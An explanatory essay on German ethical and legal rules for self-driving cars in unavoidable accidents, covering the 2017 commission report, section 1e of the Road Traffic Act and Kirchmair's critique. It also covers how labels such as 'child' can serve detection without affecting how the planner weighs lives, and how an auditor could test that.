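*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a German government commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, sets out 20 ethical rules. In an unavoidable accident, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

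The commission also holds that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised. It wants designers to make vehicles drive carefully enough to prevent such situations, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. This also applies to ordinary lane positioning, and counts against moving towards the person on the verge to gain distance from a lorry.

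Germany adopted part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act, requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. When harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

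Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that the law should settle these dilemmas instead of leaving them to companies, and that the German act does too little to settle them. In his view, the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to minimise harm, potentially even by weighing numbers of lives. This goes further than the commission, whose rules forbid offsetting victims against one another but may allow programming that reduces injuries overall. Section 1e doesn't specify whether a car may save three people instead of one.

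Vehicle mass isn't a personal characteristic on the commission's list, so these rules don't appear to forbid a "heavy vehicle" class. Labels such as "child" and "wheelchair" are more delicate because they reveal a person's age or physical constitution, but a car may need them to predict that a child will run into the road or that a wheelchair user will take longer to cross. Removing these labels could also make the car less fair. Hölzer notes that small people are harder for sensors to detect, and that developers need labels for different groups to improve detection and to check whether the software misses some groups more often than others.

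A team can keep the class "child" for detection and prediction but stop it from affecting the weight the planner gives to a person's life. An auditor could test this by replaying a simulated emergency and changing one person's label from "adult" to "child" while keeping the predicted movement and risk of injury the same. If the car then steers towards someone else, the planner is using age to decide whom to protect.
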